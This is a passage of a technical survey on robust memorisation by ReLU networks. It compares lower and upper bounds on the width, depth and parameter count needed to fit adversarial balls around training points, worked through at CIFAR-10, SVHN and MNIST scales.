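Li, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, had already shown that a network of moderate size can fit all the balls, but only for two classes and for radii below s/2, half the largest possible radius. Their proof covers both the Euclidean and the maximum norm. At each training point labelled +1, they place a bump of the form 1/(1 + Cuᵐ), where u is the distance from the point (squared in the Euclidean case) and C and m are large enough to make the bump drop sharply. A ReLU network approximates each bump closely enough that its output is above 3/4 inside that point's ball and below 1/(2N) in every ball labelled −1.

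The network then multiplies the sum of the bumps by 4 and subtracts 5/2, which gives the output the correct sign in every ball. In a ball labelled +1, a single bump makes the output greater than 4 × 3/4 − 5/2 = 1/2. In a ball labelled −1, each of the at most N bumps is below 1/(2N), so the output is less than 4 × 1/2 − 5/2 = −1/2.

The number of parameters is of order Nd log(d/r), plus N times a power of log(N/r), which is slightly more than the order Nd of the exact-label network. The two networks differ much more in shape. Li and colleagues compute all the bumps side by side, so the width grows roughly like Nd while the depth stays small. Yu and colleagues process the training points one after another, so the depth grows with N and the width doesn't.

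The limit of s/2 matters more for some datasets than for others. CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255 has ρ = 0.30. Grouping its ten classes into two cannot reduce the separation, so Li and colleagues' theorem covers any such grouping. The theorem doesn't cover SVHN at the same radius (ρ = 0.67) or MNIST at radius 0.3 (ρ = 0.81).

The method could probably work beyond this limit. A ball labelled −1 is at least 2s − r from the centre of a bump, which is more than r whenever r is below s. A sharper bump could fit into the remaining gap, but it would need more parameters.

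The simplest proof that such a network exists does not specify its size. Since ρ is below 1, some continuous function equals the label on every ball. The universal approximation theorem states that a network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as desired, provided the layer is wide enough. If the error is below one half, the output is still closest to the right label, so the network fits every ball. Yu and colleagues use this argument to show that two layers are always enough.

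Standard ways to make the approximation explicit lead to enormous networks. Li and colleagues approximate a distance-based classifier over the whole unit cube, so that it works for any two separated sets, including infinite ones. Their upper bound on the number of parameters is roughly 1/(s − r) raised to the power d. With CIFAR-10's values, and ignoring constants, the bound has more than 3,400 digits. Yu and colleagues' network is much smaller because it only has to be right on N balls and can output anything elsewhere.

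### Between the balls

In the two-point example, the output falls from 1 at (0.3, 0) to 2/3 at about (0.43, 0), then rises to 2 at (0.7, 0). It passes 1.5 at (0.6, 0), so the predicted label changes there instead of at the midpoint. This happens only because E₂'s larger label makes it steeper than E₁. Swapping the two labels would move the boundary to (0.4, 0).

With more classes, the network also predicts labels that no nearby training point has. Suppose a CIFAR-10 image is in class 10. On the 255-step brightness scale, 2(s − r) is 38 steps, so the output falls from 10 to 0 as the total overshoot grows from 0 to 38 steps. If no other training point is nearby, the prediction changes to class 9 after about 2 steps, to class 8 after about 6, and so on down to class 1. At a corner of the ball, moving two colour values one step further each is enough to change the prediction.

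Farther away, every Eᵢ is negative and the output is zero. The closest label is then 1, so the network predicts class 1 for any image that isn't nearly a copy of a training image. If all 3,072 colour values of a new image differ from those of a training image by 9 steps instead of the permitted 8, the total overshoot is 3,072 steps, about 80 times the amount that brings Eᵢ to zero. Few test images are likely to be close enough to a training image to get a positive output. Accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set should therefore be about 10%, the same as always guessing one class, even though the network's robust error on the training set is zero.

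Networks trained in practice behave quite differently from this construction. Yang and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network did far better than guessing on test images, even under attack, so training must have found a function that is useful far from the training images. The construction can't explain this, because the only property of the images it uses is their separation, and it works just as well for random labels. Yu and colleagues say they do not study generalisation.

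The construction also doesn't show that an ordinary image classifier can reach zero adversarial loss. A ResNet-18 has 18 main layers and reuses the same weights across different parts of an image, so nobody could copy the 100,001-layer network into it. Some other choice of weights may let a ResNet-18 fit every ball, but showing this would take a separate proof or a training run that finds them.

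## How wide the network must be

The exact-label network of Yu and colleagues has width 3d + 1, or 9,217 units for CIFAR-10. Fitting the training points alone takes far less width, and *Logarithmic Width Suffices for Robust Memorization* cites a construction that memorises any number of points with width 12. Fitting the balls around the points takes more width because a narrow first layer maps some different inputs to the same output.

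### What a narrow first layer merges

The first hidden layer computes σ(Wx + b), where W is a matrix with d columns and one row for each of the layer's m units. If m is smaller than d, some nonzero vector v satisfies Wv = 0. Then W(x + v) = Wx for every input x, so the first layer gives x and x + v the same output. Later layers receive only that output, so the whole network also gives x and x + v the same output. The vectors v that satisfy Wv = 0 form the null space of W, which has at least d − m dimensions.

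A network that fits every ball must never merge two points from differently labelled balls. If xᵢ and xⱼ are training points with different labels, then subtracting a point in one ball from a point in the other can give any vector within 2r of xᵢ − xⱼ. The null space must therefore stay at least 2r away from xᵢ − xⱼ. (This is for balls without their boundary.)

When r is zero, the null space only has to avoid a finite number of vectors xᵢ − xⱼ, so a single row is enough, as in Zhang and colleagues' projection onto a line. As r grows, the null space has to avoid a ball around each of these vectors, which is much harder when the null space has many dimensions.

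### A dataset that needs ρ²d units

Kim and colleagues derive a lower bound on width from this, using a dataset of d + 1 points. The origin has one label, and the d standard basis vectors have the other. The basis vector eⱼ has a 1 in coordinate j and zeros elsewhere. Each basis vector is at distance 1 from the origin, so s = 1/2 and 2r = ρ. Every basis vector must therefore be at least ρ from the null space Z.

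If Z has k dimensions, the squared distances from the basis vectors to Z add up to exactly d − k. To see this, let P be the matrix that projects onto Z. By Pythagoras, the squared distance from eⱼ to Z is 1 minus the squared length of Peⱼ. That squared length is the j-th diagonal entry of P, and the diagonal entries of a projection matrix add up to the dimension of the space it projects onto. Since k is at least d − m,

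$$d\rho^2 \;\le\; \sum_{j=1}^{d} \mathrm{dist}(e_j, Z)^2 \;=\; d-k \;\le\; m$$

The first layer therefore needs at least ρ²d units, whatever the later layers do.

In three dimensions, suppose the first layer has one unit, which adds the three coordinates. Over the ball around the origin, the sum ranges from −√3·r to √3·r. Over each of the other balls, it ranges from 1 − √3·r to 1 + √3·r. These intervals do not overlap until ρ reaches 1/√3, or about 0.58. The lower bound gives the same limit, because 3ρ² exceeds 1 above it. The layer needs at least two units above ρ = 0.58 and three above 0.82.

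In any dimension, the sum of the coordinates is 0 at the origin and 1 at every basis vector, so a linear classifier that thresholds this sum at 1/2 classifies every training point correctly. The network needs the extra width only to classify the balls around these points.

The argument also works for other values of N. With fewer than d + 1 points, Kim and colleagues leave out some basis vectors. The squared distances of the remaining N − 1 still add up to at most m, so m must be at least ρ²(N − 1). With more than d + 1 points, they add 2e₁, 3e₁ and so on, with the same label as the basis vectors. These are farther from the origin and don't change s. The general bound is

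$$m \;\ge\; \rho^2 \min\{N-1,\ d\}$$

The N − 1 makes sense because any N points lie in a flat subset of at most N − 1 dimensions. Projecting onto that subset preserves every distance between the points, so a first layer never needs many more units than there are training points to keep Euclidean balls apart.

### A higher bound for cubes

The same lower bound holds in the maximum norm. The dataset still has s = 1/2, and a cube of radius r contains the Euclidean ball of radius r, so fitting the cubes is at least as hard. For ρ above 1/2, Kim and colleagues prove that the first layer needs min(N − 1, d) units, with no factor of ρ².

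A short calculation shows why for N = d + 1. Suppose that the first layer has fewer than d units. Its null space then contains a nonzero vector z, which we can rescale so that its largest coordinate in absolute value is a 1 in some position j. Consider the points

$$x = \tfrac12 e_j + \tfrac14 z \qquad\text{and}\qquad x' = \tfrac12 e_j - \tfrac14 z$$

The difference between x and x′ is z/2, so the network gives them the same output. In every coordinate, x is within 1/4 of eⱼ and x′ is within 1/4 of the origin. When ρ is above 1/2, the radius r = ρ/2 is above 1/4, so x and x′ lie in cubes with different labels and must get different outputs.

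Yu and colleagues had already shown that for any N of at least d + 1, some dataset and some radius below s require width d. According to Kim and colleagues, this result covers ratios of 0.8 and above, and their own also covers smaller datasets and ratios between 0.5 and 0.8.

Width d is also nearly enough. *Logarithmic Width Suffices for Robust Memorization* proves that a network of width d + 4 can fit every cube at any ρ below 1, and one of width d + 6 can do the same for Euclidean balls. These networks are about a third as wide as Yu and colleagues' because they compare the input with a training point one coordinate at a time, but they need roughly d times as many layers.

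These lower bounds hold at any depth, but with only one hidden layer, the width has to grow with N itself. Yu and colleagues show that, with at least five classes and more than nine points, there is a dataset of N points on which every such network with N hidden units fails to be robust at some radius below s. Zhang and colleagues' construction for fitting points has exactly N hidden units, so changing its weights cannot make it robust on every dataset.

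### Projecting balls into fewer dimensions

When ρ is small, ρ²d can be below 1, and the bound above places no useful limit on the width. Much narrower networks can then reach zero adversarial training loss, because the first layer can project the data into a few dimensions without making differently labelled balls overlap.

The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, the standard result on such projections, states that any N points can be mapped linearly into k dimensions with every squared distance between them changing by at most a fraction ε, if k is at least a constant times (log N)/ε². This bound on k does not depend on the original dimension d.

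However, the lemma controls only the distances between the N points, and each ball contains infinitely many others. *Logarithmic Width Suffices for Robust Memorization* gives an example with two training points, the origin and e₁. The map takes (x₁, x₂, x₃, …) to

$$\Big(x_1 - \frac{x_2}{r},\ x_3,\ x_4,\ \dots\Big)$$

and keeps as many of the later coordinates as k allows. The two training points are still exactly 1 apart, so the map satisfies the lemma. But it also takes −r·e₂, on the edge of the origin's ball, to the same place as e₁. The map stretches the second coordinate by a factor of 1/r, which turns each ball into a long ellipsoid that reaches the other training point. This happens for every r above zero.

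An orthogonal projection avoids the problem because it never lengthens a vector. It maps a Euclidean ball of radius r in d dimensions to a ball of radius r in k dimensions. But it also brings the centres closer together. If we choose the k-dimensional subspace at random, the distance between two centres is typically multiplied by about √(k/d), so the robustness ratio rises from ρ to about ρ√(d/k). The new ratio stays below 1 only if k is more than about ρ²d, which is also the lower bound that Kim and colleagues obtained from the basis vectors.

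Some pairs of points shrink more than usual. The probability that a given pair shrinks by a further factor of ε is at most (√e·ε)ᵏ, and there are up to N²/2 pairs. The proof must therefore allow for an ε of about N^(−2/k) to find a projection that keeps every pair apart. This factor stays constant if k grows in proportion to log N.

The resulting theorem says that a network of width k, for k between 7 and d + 5, can fit the Euclidean balls of any dataset of N points if

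$$\rho \;\le\; \frac{1}{4\sqrt e}\,\sqrt{\frac{k-6}{d}}\;N^{-2/(k-6)}$$

The first layer projects onto k − 6 dimensions, and the other six units store intermediate results while later layers compute distances. The headline version of the theorem omits the factor √(k − 6), but the proof gives the stronger form that includes it. The paper divides the radius by 2s, the distance between classes, so its ratio is half of ρ.

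If k − 6 is about 2 log N, the last factor is about 1/e. The width k is then 28 for 50,000 points and 34 for a million. At CIFAR-10's dimension, a width of 28 is enough for ratios up to about 0.0048.

### Why the width must grow with log N

The same paper proves a converse. For any k up to d − 1, if

$$\rho \;>\; 4832\,N^{-2/k}$$

then there is a dataset of N points whose Euclidean balls no network of width k can fit, however deep it is. Put another way, the width must be at least 2 log N / log(4832/ρ) for some datasets. At a fixed ratio, a network of constant width such as 12 therefore fails on some datasets once N is large enough.

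The proof builds a dataset for which every possible null space leads to a conflict. It uses k + 1 of the d dimensions and places the points on two spheres around the origin:

- The points with one label lie on an inner sphere of radius R = 2√(rs), close enough together that every point of the sphere is within r of one of them.
- The points with the other label lie on an outer sphere of radius R + 2s, close enough together that every point of that sphere is within R of one of them.

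A first layer with k units has a null space of at least d − k dimensions, so the null space shares a line through the origin with the space spanned by the k + 1 chosen dimensions. This line crosses the outer sphere within R of some training point b, so it also crosses the sphere of radius R centred at b, at some vector v.

Every point on this sphere is within r of b minus some inner training point. So v equals b minus some point a′ in an inner ball. Since v is in the null space, the network gives b and a′ the same output, but they must have different labels.

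The number of balls of radius r needed to cover a k-dimensional sphere of radius R grows like (R/r)ᵏ, and here R/r = 2/√ρ. The dataset therefore needs about N = (c/√ρ)ᵏ points for some constant c. Solving for ρ gives the factor N^(−2/k) in the theorem.

### The bounds at CIFAR-10's size

The table applies these results to Euclidean balls with N = 50,000 and d = 3,072. Each of the two lower bounds is the smallest width that its theorem does not rule out. The last two columns give widths that are enough for every dataset of this size.

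| ρ | Lower bound from the basis vectors | Lower bound from the two spheres | Enough, by the general theorems | Enough, by direct calculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 2 | 46 | 21 |
| 0.1 | 31 | 3 | 1,385 | 101 |
| 0.3 | 277 | 3 | 3,078 | 449 |

At ρ = 0.3, the two-sphere bound rules out only widths 1 and 2. Ruling out width 10 would take about 10²¹ training points. The bound describes how the required width grows as N tends to infinity, but its constant of 4,832 makes it very weak for datasets of ordinary size. The basis-vector bound is much stronger here because ρ is well above 1/√d ≈ 0.018.

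The general projection theorem covers ratios only up to about 0.15, even at its largest permitted width, so the table uses d + 6 for ρ = 0.3. Kim and colleagues use a sharper projection lemma that keeps the balls apart in 6.25ρ²d dimensions, or 1,728 at this ratio. They conclude that a width of order ρ²d is enough up to logarithmic factors, which matches their lower bound whenever N exceeds d.

We can do better by applying the random-projection argument directly to these values of N, d and ρ. Suppose that we project onto 443 dimensions. Two differently labelled balls can overlap afterwards only if the squared distance between their centres shrinks to 0.624 of its expected value or less. A standard estimate, which the logarithmic-width proof also uses, bounds the probability of this by

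$$\exp\!\Big(-\tfrac{443}{2}\,\big(0.624 - 1 - \log 0.624\big)\Big) \approx 6\times 10^{-10}$$

There are at most 1.25 billion pairs, so the expected number of overlaps is about 0.8. Because this is below 1, at least one projection produces no overlaps. Adding the six extra units gives a width of 449. The worst-case width for Euclidean balls at this size and ratio is therefore between 277 and 449.

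We know much less about cubes. CIFAR-10's ratio of 0.30 comes from distances in the maximum norm, and the basis-vector bound gives a lower bound of 277 units for cubes too (or 270 with the unrounded ratio of 8/27). But projection works poorly for cubes because their corners are far from the centre, so the projection theorem for the maximum norm covers only much smaller ratios. The best general guarantee at ρ = 0.3 requires a width of d + 4, or 3,076, which is more than ten times the lower bound.

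The gap between the necessary and sufficient widths almost closes for larger ratios. SVHN images also have 3,072 dimensions, and the ratio at radius 8/255 is 0.67. Since this is above 1/2, some dataset of the same size and ratio needs a width of 3,072. A width of 3,076 is always enough. MNIST images have 784 dimensions, and the ratio at radius 0.3 is 0.81, so the corresponding widths are 784 and 788.

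These lower bounds are for the hardest datasets, and CIFAR-10 may need far fewer than 270 units. As an image, the origin is all black, and each basis vector is black except for one colour value of one pixel at full brightness. A classifier has to detect a change in each of the 3,072 values separately. In photographs, neighbouring pixels tend to change together, so fewer projections might be enough to keep the balls around them apart, but none of the theorems measures how many are needed.

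The bounds also don't rule out the networks people normally train. The 512-unit network that fitted random labels satisfies the basis-vector bound at ρ = 0.3. The first layer of the usual CIFAR-10 version of ResNet-18 outputs 65,536 numbers (64 channels of 32 × 32), more than twenty times the input dimension. If such a network fails to fit the balls, a narrow first layer is unlikely to be the reason.

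### Whether small cubes can still need width d

Another proposition by Yu and colleagues appears to contradict the logarithmic result. It states that for any radius r and any distance greater than 2r, no network narrower than d can fit some dataset whose classes are at least that far apart in the maximum norm. This covers every ratio below 1, however small.

But *Logarithmic Width Suffices for Robust Memorization* also proves its projection theorem for the maximum norm. A network of width k can fit the cubes of every dataset of N points if

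$$\rho \;\le\; \frac{1}{4\sqrt e\,d}\;N^{-2/(k-6)}$$

At ρ = 0.00003, a width of 50 is enough for any dataset with CIFAR-10's number of training points (N = 50,000) and input dimension (d = 3,072), so the width doesn't need to be as large as d.

The two results are compatible only if N can grow as ρ shrinks. This is an inference from the later theorem, because Yu and colleagues' proposition does not specify how N is chosen. If N can grow, the two-sphere construction supports their conclusion. In its maximum-norm version, once ρ is above 4832√d·N^(−2/k), there is a dataset that no network of width k can fit with zero adversarial loss. For k = d − 1 and any fixed ρ, this condition holds when N is large enough.

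With d = 3,072 and ρ = 0.3, however, this construction rules out width d − 1 only when the number of points N has more than 9,000 digits. For ρ above 1/2, a dataset of only d + 1 points, the origin and the basis vectors, requires width d.

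## How many parameters and how much depth are needed

The lower bound on width also gives a lower bound on the number of parameters. In a fully connected network, each first-layer unit has d weights and a bias, so a first layer of ρ²d units has about ρ²d² parameters. The later layers have to store the labels, and the number of parameters needed for this grows with N.

### Memorising the points alone

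A family of networks shatters a set of points if, for every way of giving each point one of two labels, some choice of weights produces those labels. The VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set that the family shatters. Straight lines in the plane, with one label on each side, can label the corners of a triangle in all eight ways, but there are no four points that they can label in all sixteen ways, so their VC dimension is 3.

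In 1995, Goldberg and Jerrum proved that the VC dimension of ReLU networks with P parameters is at most a constant times P². Their proof counts the label patterns a network can produce. A computation with P real parameters and t arithmetic steps can produce at most roughly (N·2ᵗ)ᴾ patterns on N points, and shattering those points requires all 2ᴺ patterns, so N cannot be much larger than P(t + log N). The P² bound follows because the number of steps in a network is roughly proportional to P. An architecture that memorises every dataset of N points must shatter N points, so it needs at least about √N parameters.

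Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir showed in *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) that about √N parameters are also enough, ignoring logarithmic factors and the d weights that read the input. For CIFAR-10, √N is only about 224, so the 3,072 input weights outnumber the parameters that the lower bound requires for storing the labels.

Their network packs many labels into the binary digits of a single weight. It first projects the training points onto a line and stretches the line until neighbouring points are at least 2 apart. Suppose four points land at 3, 6, 9 and 12 and have labels 2, 1, 3 and 1. The positions in four-digit binary are 0011, 0110, 1001 and 1100, which are joined to form the number 13,980. The labels in two-digit binary are joined to form 10011101, or 157. Given an input at position 9, the network reads the positions out of 13,980 one at a time, finds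 a match at the third, and returns the third label in 157, which is 3.

The network reads the digits by repeatedly applying a triangle-shaped function, which doubles a number and folds it back into a fixed range. Each application takes a few ReLU units and extracts one more digit. All the blocks of points share the part of the network that reads digits, so longer blocks require fewer stored weights but more layers. The number of weights and the number of layers balance when there are about √N blocks of about √N points each, up to logarithmic factors.

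The weights need far more than the 53 binary digits that an ordinary double-precision number holds. With CIFAR-10's dimensions, Vardi and colleagues' formulas give about 880 blocks of 57 images. If the two closest images differ by one brightness step in one colour value, each image's position takes 55 binary digits, so each block needs a weight of about 3,100 digits.

Vardi and colleagues prove that the number of parameters can grow more slowly than N only if the weights have many bits. A network with P parameters and B bits per weight has a VC dimension at most of order P(B + log P). If B is 32, fitting 50,000 two-class labels requires about 1,200 parameters, ignoring constants, and this number grows almost in proportion to N.

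The theorem also requires a minimum distance δ between any two training points, including points with the same label, and the depth grows with log(1/δ). Some such condition is necessary because, as a 1997 result by Eduardo Sontag cited by Vardi and colleagues shows, networks whose number of parameters grows more slowly than N cannot shatter some sets of N points.

### Why packed digits fail on balls

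The projection has to stretch distances by a factor of order N²√d/δ to keep the closest pair of N points apart on a line, and it stretches the balls by the same factor. At CIFAR-10's size, the guarantee therefore extends to balls only if ρ is below about 10⁻¹¹.

With larger balls, a perturbed image can land on the stored position of another image, and the network returns the other image's label. In the example, a perturbation that moves an input from 9 to 12 changes the output from 3 to 1. If the perturbed image lands between stored positions, it matches none of them.

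### Balls force the network to shatter more points

Kim and colleagues show that a network family able to fit N large balls must shatter more than N points. They place these points on the edges of the balls and move the balls according to the labels.

Consider the points e₁ = (1, 0) and e₂ = (0, 1) in the plane. To force the label + at e₁ and − at e₂, we place a + training point at (1, −1) and a − training point at (−1, 1). These are 2√2 apart, so s = √2. If the balls have radius 1, e₁ lies on the edge of the + ball and e₂ on the edge of the − ball, so by continuity a network that fits both balls must give both points the intended labels. To label both points +, we place the + training point at (1, 1) and the − training point at (−1, −1). Swapping + and − gives the other two labellings, so a family that can fit any two balls at ρ = 1/√2, or about 0.71, can label e₁ and e₂ in all four ways.

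With k coordinates, the two training points have entries of +1 and −1 and lie 2√k apart. Each basis vector with the label + agrees with the + training point in one coordinate and differs from it by 1 in the others, so it is at distance √(k − 1). The ball reaches it if ρ√k is at least √(k − 1), which is the same as

$$k \;\le\; \frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

Kim and colleagues place N/2 such pairs far apart from one another. The family must then shatter about kN/2 points, and the limit on the VC dimension gives

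$$P \;\ge\; c\,\sqrt{\frac{N}{1-\rho^2}}$$

for some constant c. Since there are only d basis vectors, k cannot exceed d. It reaches d at ρ = √(1 − 1/d), where the bound becomes c√(Nd). Li and colleagues had already proved a bound of this order for sufficiently large ρ, but without saying how large.

The improvement over ordinary memorisation is small at most ratios. With k = 2, the family must shatter N points, which ordinary memorisation already requires. The argument improves on this only when k is at least 3, where ρ is at least 0.816. At CIFAR-10's dimension, it reaches full strength at ρ = 0.9998, where √(Nd) is about 12,400.

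A dense first layer needs far more parameters than that. Near ρ = 1, the width bound alone requires about d², or 9.4 million. The shattering bound would be larger only if N exceeded d³, about 29 billion images.

### How the sufficient size grows with the balls

Kim and colleagues give upper bounds for Euclidean balls in three ranges of ρ. The table omits constant and logarithmic factors and the parameters applied directly to the input.

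| Robustness ratio ρ | Limits at CIFAR-10's size | Parameters | Width | Depth | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1/(5N√d) | Up to 0.00000007 | √N | Constant | √N | Exact fit on every ball |
| From 1/(5N√d) to 1/(5√d) | Up to 0.0036 | N√(ρ√d) | Constant | N√(ρ√d) | Arbitrarily small error at random points of each ball |
| From 1/(5√d) to 1 | 0.0036 to 1 | Nd²ρ⁴ | ρ²d | N | Exact fit on every ball |

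For the smallest balls, robustness costs nothing extra, because the network needs the same √N parameters as ordinary memorisation. It gets there by turning each ball into a single whole number before it uses Vardi and colleagues' packed digits:

1. The first layer projects the data onto m dimensions, where m is of order log N. It scales the result so that differently labelled centres are at least √m apart and every ball has a radius of at most 1/(4N).
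2. The next layer shifts all the points so that every coordinate of every centre is at least 1/(3N) from a whole number.
3. The network rounds each coordinate down. This divides the space into unit cells, and the network combines the rounded coordinates into one number for each cell.
4. The packed digits supply the label for each cell number.

A suitable shift always exists, because in each coordinate one centre rules out a fraction 2/(3N) of the possible shifts, so N centres rule out at most two thirds. After the shift, a ball of radius 1/(4N) cannot reach a cell wall, so all its points get the same cell number. Centres with the same label may share a cell, but centres with different labels cannot, because any two points in one cell are less than √m apart.

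The grid tolerates balls about N times larger than a projection onto a line does, because the grid only has to keep each of the N centres clear of the walls, whereas the projection has to keep even the closest of about N²/2 pairs of centres apart.

Rounding down is a step function, which a ReLU network can only approximate with a steep ramp. The ramp gives the wrong value in a thin strip along each wall. Kim and colleagues make the strip 1/(4N) wide, but a ball can come within 1/(12N) of a wall, so their proof needs strips a third as wide. A steeper ramp makes them narrow enough without changing the order of the parameter count.

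### An arbitrarily small error is not zero loss

Once ρ exceeds 1/(5N√d), no single shift of the grid is guaranteed to keep every ball away from the walls, so Kim and colleagues divide the training points into groups and use a separate shift for each. A group of n balls fits if their radius is at most about 1/n of a cell's width, which allows groups of about 1/(ρ√d) points. There are then about Nρ√d groups, and each needs about as many parameters as the square root of its size, for a total of about N√(ρ√d).

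While the network handles one group, balls from the other groups may cross a cell wall. Part of such a ball lies in the thin strip where the rounding is wrong, so the output there can be wrong too. Kim and colleagues measure this error as the highest probability, over all the balls, that the output is wrong at a point drawn uniformly at random from the ball. They can make this probability arbitrarily small, but not zero, by making the ramps steeper.

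An adversary looks for the points where a network fails, so a network that misclassifies only one in a billion randomly sampled points could still have a robust error of 100%. PGD might also miss these points, because the output is flat outside the strip and gives it no gradient to follow.

Replacing some of the ReLU units with units that jump from 0 to 1 would remove the strips and make the fit exact. With ReLU units alone, the known construction that reaches zero adversarial loss in this range uses more parameters. Kim and colleagues calculate that this construction, from *Logarithmic Width Suffices for Robust Memorization*, needs about N parameters, up to logarithmic factors, for any ρ up to 1/√d.

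For larger balls, log N dimensions are too few to keep them apart, so the width has to rise to about ρ²d. A dense weight matrix between two layers of that width has about ρ⁴d² entries. The network has about N layers, so it has about Nd²ρ⁴ parameters in total. Kim and colleagues also allow each weight in this network about N bits.

### Trading width for depth

For ordinary memorisation, a deeper network can be narrower and have fewer parameters overall. Vardi and colleagues show that a network of depth L, for L up to √N, needs about N/L parameters. Yang and Yang (2026), in *Memorization capacity of deep ReLU neural networks characterized by width and depth*, make the role of width explicit. For points in the unit ball at least δ apart, with C classes and a fixed input dimension, they construct networks of width W and depth L that satisfy

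$$W^2L^2\log W \;\le\; c\,N\big(\log(1/\delta)+\log C\big)$$

They also prove that if 1/δ grows like a power of N, W²L² must be at least of order N, up to logarithms. So the width W times the depth L must be at least about √N. A dense network has about W²L parameters, or about N/L when WL is about √N. Doubling the depth then halves both the width and the number of parameters.

A wider network can read several of the packed digits in one step, but each additional digit doubles the number of units needed.

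The trade-off disappears when points are extremely close together. If log(1/δ) is of order N, Yang and Yang's lower bound becomes W²L ≥ cN, so the number of parameters has to grow at least in proportion to N at any depth.

The explicit constants in their theorem also show that √N alone is a poor guide to the number of parameters needed for a dataset of ordinary size. With CIFAR-10's dimensions, one brightness step as the smallest distance, and their settings for bounded width, the network has width 22 and 5,221 hidden layers. If every layer has the full width, the network has about 2.6 million parameters. Zhang and colleagues' two-layer network uses 103,072 for the same task. By the same formulas, packed digits would save parameters only for datasets larger than about 40 million images.

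No one seems to have published a comparable trade-off for robust memorisation. Any such trade-off would have to take a different form, because extra depth cannot make up for a first layer that is too narrow.

Two layers are enough, but Yu and colleagues showed that a two-layer network needs more than N hidden units for some datasets. For N = 50,000 and d = 3,072, a dense two-layer network that wide has more than 153 million parameters.

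Results about ordinary memorisation account for part of the range between these extremes. The bound of N/L comes from a sharper limit on the VC dimension of networks with L layers. For the points that Kim and colleagues shatter, the same limit gives a bound of about N/(L(1 − ρ²)) parameters, which rises to Nd/L near ρ = 1. For an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, Nd/L is 8.5 million. At ρ = 0.3 the bound is about 3,100, well below the number of parameters the first layer requires.

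These lower bounds do not settle whether robust memorisation at moderate ratios needs a deep network. Kim and colleagues use about N layers for large balls and Yu and colleagues use 2N + 1, but Li and colleagues fit balls with ρ below 1/2 using few layers and a width of order Nd.

### The bounds beside real networks

At ρ = 0.3, Kim and colleagues' lower bound is 277 first-layer units. Each unit has 3,072 weights and one bias, so the layer needs at least 851,221 parameters, with no constants omitted. Their upper bound, Nd²ρ⁴, is 3.8 billion parameters, ignoring constants and logarithms. The previous upper bound at this ratio was of order Nd², about 120 times as large.

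The estimate of 3.8 billion parameters is probably too low. At the edge of the large-ball range, where ρ is 0.0036, the same formula gives 80 parameters, fewer than the number of inputs. One of the constants missing from the formula comes from the projection, which needs 1,728 dimensions here according to Kim and colleagues' lemma. A dense 1,728 × 1,728 matrix has about 3 million entries, so 50,000 such matrices have about 150 billion entries. With the 443 dimensions from the direct calculation, the total would be about 10 billion.

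However, CIFAR-10's ratio of 0.30 is for cubes. The lower bound of 851,221 parameters also applies to cubes, but the upper bound relies on projection, so it does not hold for cubes in every dataset. Yu and colleagues' network works for cubes at any ratio below 1, but it has 2.8 trillion parameters when stored densely.

| Network or bound, for N = 50,000 and d = 3,072 | Parameters |
|---|---|
| Two-layer network that fits the points only | 103,072 |
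| Lower bound at ρ = 0.3, balls or cubes | 0.85 million |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 version | 11.2 million |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 46.2 million |
| Upper bound at ρ = 0.3, Euclidean balls, constants and logarithms ignored | 3.8 billion |
| Yu and colleagues' network for cubes, zeros counted | 2.8 trillion |

WideResNet-34-10 is a residual network with 34 layers and ten times the usual number of channels, and researchers often use it for adversarial training. Both it and ResNet-18 fall in the wide gap between the lower and upper bounds, so the bounds don't show whether either network is large enough to fit adversarial training data exactly.

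The lower bound applies only to fully connected networks. These two networks are convolutional, so the comparison with the bound is looser than it appears in the table. ResNet-18's first layer applies the same 1,728 weights at every position in the image to produce 65,536 outputs. As a dense matrix, that layer would have about 200 million entries. A convolutional layer can therefore keep all the balls apart with far fewer than 851,221 parameters.

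Larger ratios raise the lower bound. For cubes with ρ above 1/2, the first layer needs d units on the hardest datasets, so a dense network for data with SVHN's size and ratio needs at least 9.4 million parameters. The corresponding minimum for MNIST at radius 0.3 is smaller, about 615,000, because the images have only 784 pixels.

The upper bound for large balls exceeds the first-layer lower bound by a factor of Nρ², which is 4,500 at ρ = 0.3. Nobody has shown whether the number of parameters needed for large balls grows in proportion to N, as the upper bound does, or much more slowly. The abstract of the conference version of Kim and colleagues' paper claims that the bounds match, up to logarithms, at every ratio when d is comparable to N or larger. The theorems in the preprint's main text and the conference slides do not prove this. For d = N, their lower bound is of order ρ²N² and their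 upper bound is of order ρ⁴N³, so the claim must rest on a sharper result. The claim would not cover CIFAR-10, where N is 16 times d.

### Counting only nonzero weights

Much of the gap depends on whether weights equal to zero count as parameters. The first-layer bound counts d weights for every unit, even if most of them are zero. But a first layer that copies the input keeps every ball intact with only d nonzero weights, one for each unit. So if only nonzero weights count, the first-layer argument cannot show that more than about d parameters are needed. At CIFAR-10's dimension, this lowers the bound from 851,221 to at most about 3,072.

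The shattering bound does not change, because limits on the VC dimension already depend only on the number of nonzero weights. It can therefore become the larger of the two lower bounds. Near ρ = 1, √(Nd) is about 12,400, compared with 3,072 for the first layer.

Counting only nonzero parameters also lowers the upper bounds, but only for wide networks. Yu and colleagues' network, for example, falls from 2.8 trillion parameters to about 1.84 billion by their published formula. The networks for small balls have a width of order log N, so their weight matrices can contain few zeros, and Kim and colleagues find the same orders of growth whether they count all parameters or only the nonzero ones.

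For Euclidean balls at ρ = 0.3, combining two earlier results gives a much smaller network. Projecting the balls onto a fixed multiple of ρ²d dimensions keeps the projected ratio below 1/2, so Li and colleagues' construction can fit the projected balls when there are two classes. The network has on the order of Nρ²d nonzero parameters, or about 14 million before constants and logarithms. Yu and colleagues' formula gives about twelve nonzero parameters per training point and dimension, and the same factor here would bring the total to about 166 million.

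## Fitting the data with a small slope

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest change in its output per unit of distance between two inputs:

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) = \sup_{x \ne x'} \frac{|f(x)-f(x')|}{\lVert x-x'\rVert}$$

Yu and colleagues limit the slope of their controlled-slope network, where slope means the Lipschitz constant in the maximum norm. Distances in this section are Euclidean unless stated otherwise.

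If a network fits labels of +1 and −1 exactly and its Lipschitz constant L is below 1/r, it also memorises the data robustly, because its output cannot reach zero within distance 1/L of any training point. The converse is false. Robust memorisation restricts the network only inside the balls of radius r around the training points, so a network can be flat on every ball and arbitrarily steep between them.

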